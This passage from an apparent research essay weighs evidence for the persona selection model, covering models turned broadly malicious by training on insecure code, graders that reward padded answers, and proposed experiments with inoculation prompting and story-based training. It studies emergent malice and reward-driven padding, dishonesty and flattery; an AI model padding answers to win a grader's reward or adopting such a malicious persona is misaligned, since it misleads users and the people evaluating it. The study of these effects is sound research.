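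The same suspicion applies to some of the evidence for the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues explain the malice of models trained on insecure code by saying that such code suggests a malicious author. But most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly might have seemed just as natural. The defence is that insecure code only has to make malice more likely, and these models are malicious more often than the originals, though far from always. The evidence from the 38 states is more convincing, because it is hard to see how the opposite result could have supported the persona selection model.

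One prediction about padding did come from human behaviour. People use more words when they are unsure, and *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), which Borisov and colleagues cite, tests whether language models do the same. The researchers grouped answers by length and measured the model's uncertainty in each group. For open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own words. For closed models they measured how much repeated answers to the same question differed.

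The observed link between wordiness and uncertainty fits the student in the table, but a grader could also have produced it indirectly. When a model is uncertain, an answer that mentions four possibilities is more likely to include the right one. A grader that gives credit for this would reward long answers most when the model is least certain. Repeating the measurement on a base model would help, because no grader has scored its answers. If the base model is also wordier when uncertain, the habit more likely comes from human writing.

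Better tests would look for traits that the training answers could not have contained. *Story Imprinting* has a good example. In one set of stories, an adviser gives sound help with spreadsheets while the narration hints, through posture and gesture, that the adviser enjoys the work. In another set, the hints suggest dislike. Models trained on the first set chose a spreadsheet task over offering emotional support 66% of the time, compared with 16% for models trained on the second. The preference extended to tasks in neither set. The first group chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the second.

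A similar experiment on formatting would train a model to write long, bulleted answers using only questions about cooking. If the model learned only a habit, it would use more bullets on other subjects, but a character should also bring changes beyond formatting, perhaps a preference for planning tasks over casual conversation or a claim to have worked as a consultant. The training answers would have to contain no trace of those traits, since rewarding one feature also strengthens whatever tends to accompany it.

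The method in *Story Imprinting* could also test whether a network already represents the Assistant as someone who itemises. The researchers wrote stories in which the adviser's mug or sweatshirt carried a university's name, and changed only the name. GPT-4.1 picked up the quirk of advisers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the quirk of the others in 21.7%, though nobody had trained it to identify with a university. One could instead vary the layout of the adviser's written notes, using bullets in half the stories and paragraphs in the other half. If a finished assistant picked up the bullet writers' quirk more often, that might only reflect what graders had already taught it. The test would be more informative with a base model, preferably one whose training text predates ChatGPT, given a prompt that introduces a helpful assistant.

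The most direct comparison would keep the answers and the rewards the same and change only what the answers imply about the writer. Inoculation prompting, a technique Marks and colleagues describe, works this way. A model trained on insecure code does not become broadly malicious if the training prompts include a request for insecure code, because writing it then shows obedience rather than malice. To test padding, two models could be trained on identical long answers, one with prompts that mention a beginner who needs every detail and the other with prompts that mention an examiner who will award marks by the page. If the persona selection model is right, the first should become a considerate Assistant and the second a cynical one, and they should differ in flattery or honesty on unrelated questions that mention neither reader. If the grader's reward for length is the whole explanation,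 the two models should pad equally and otherwise behave the same.
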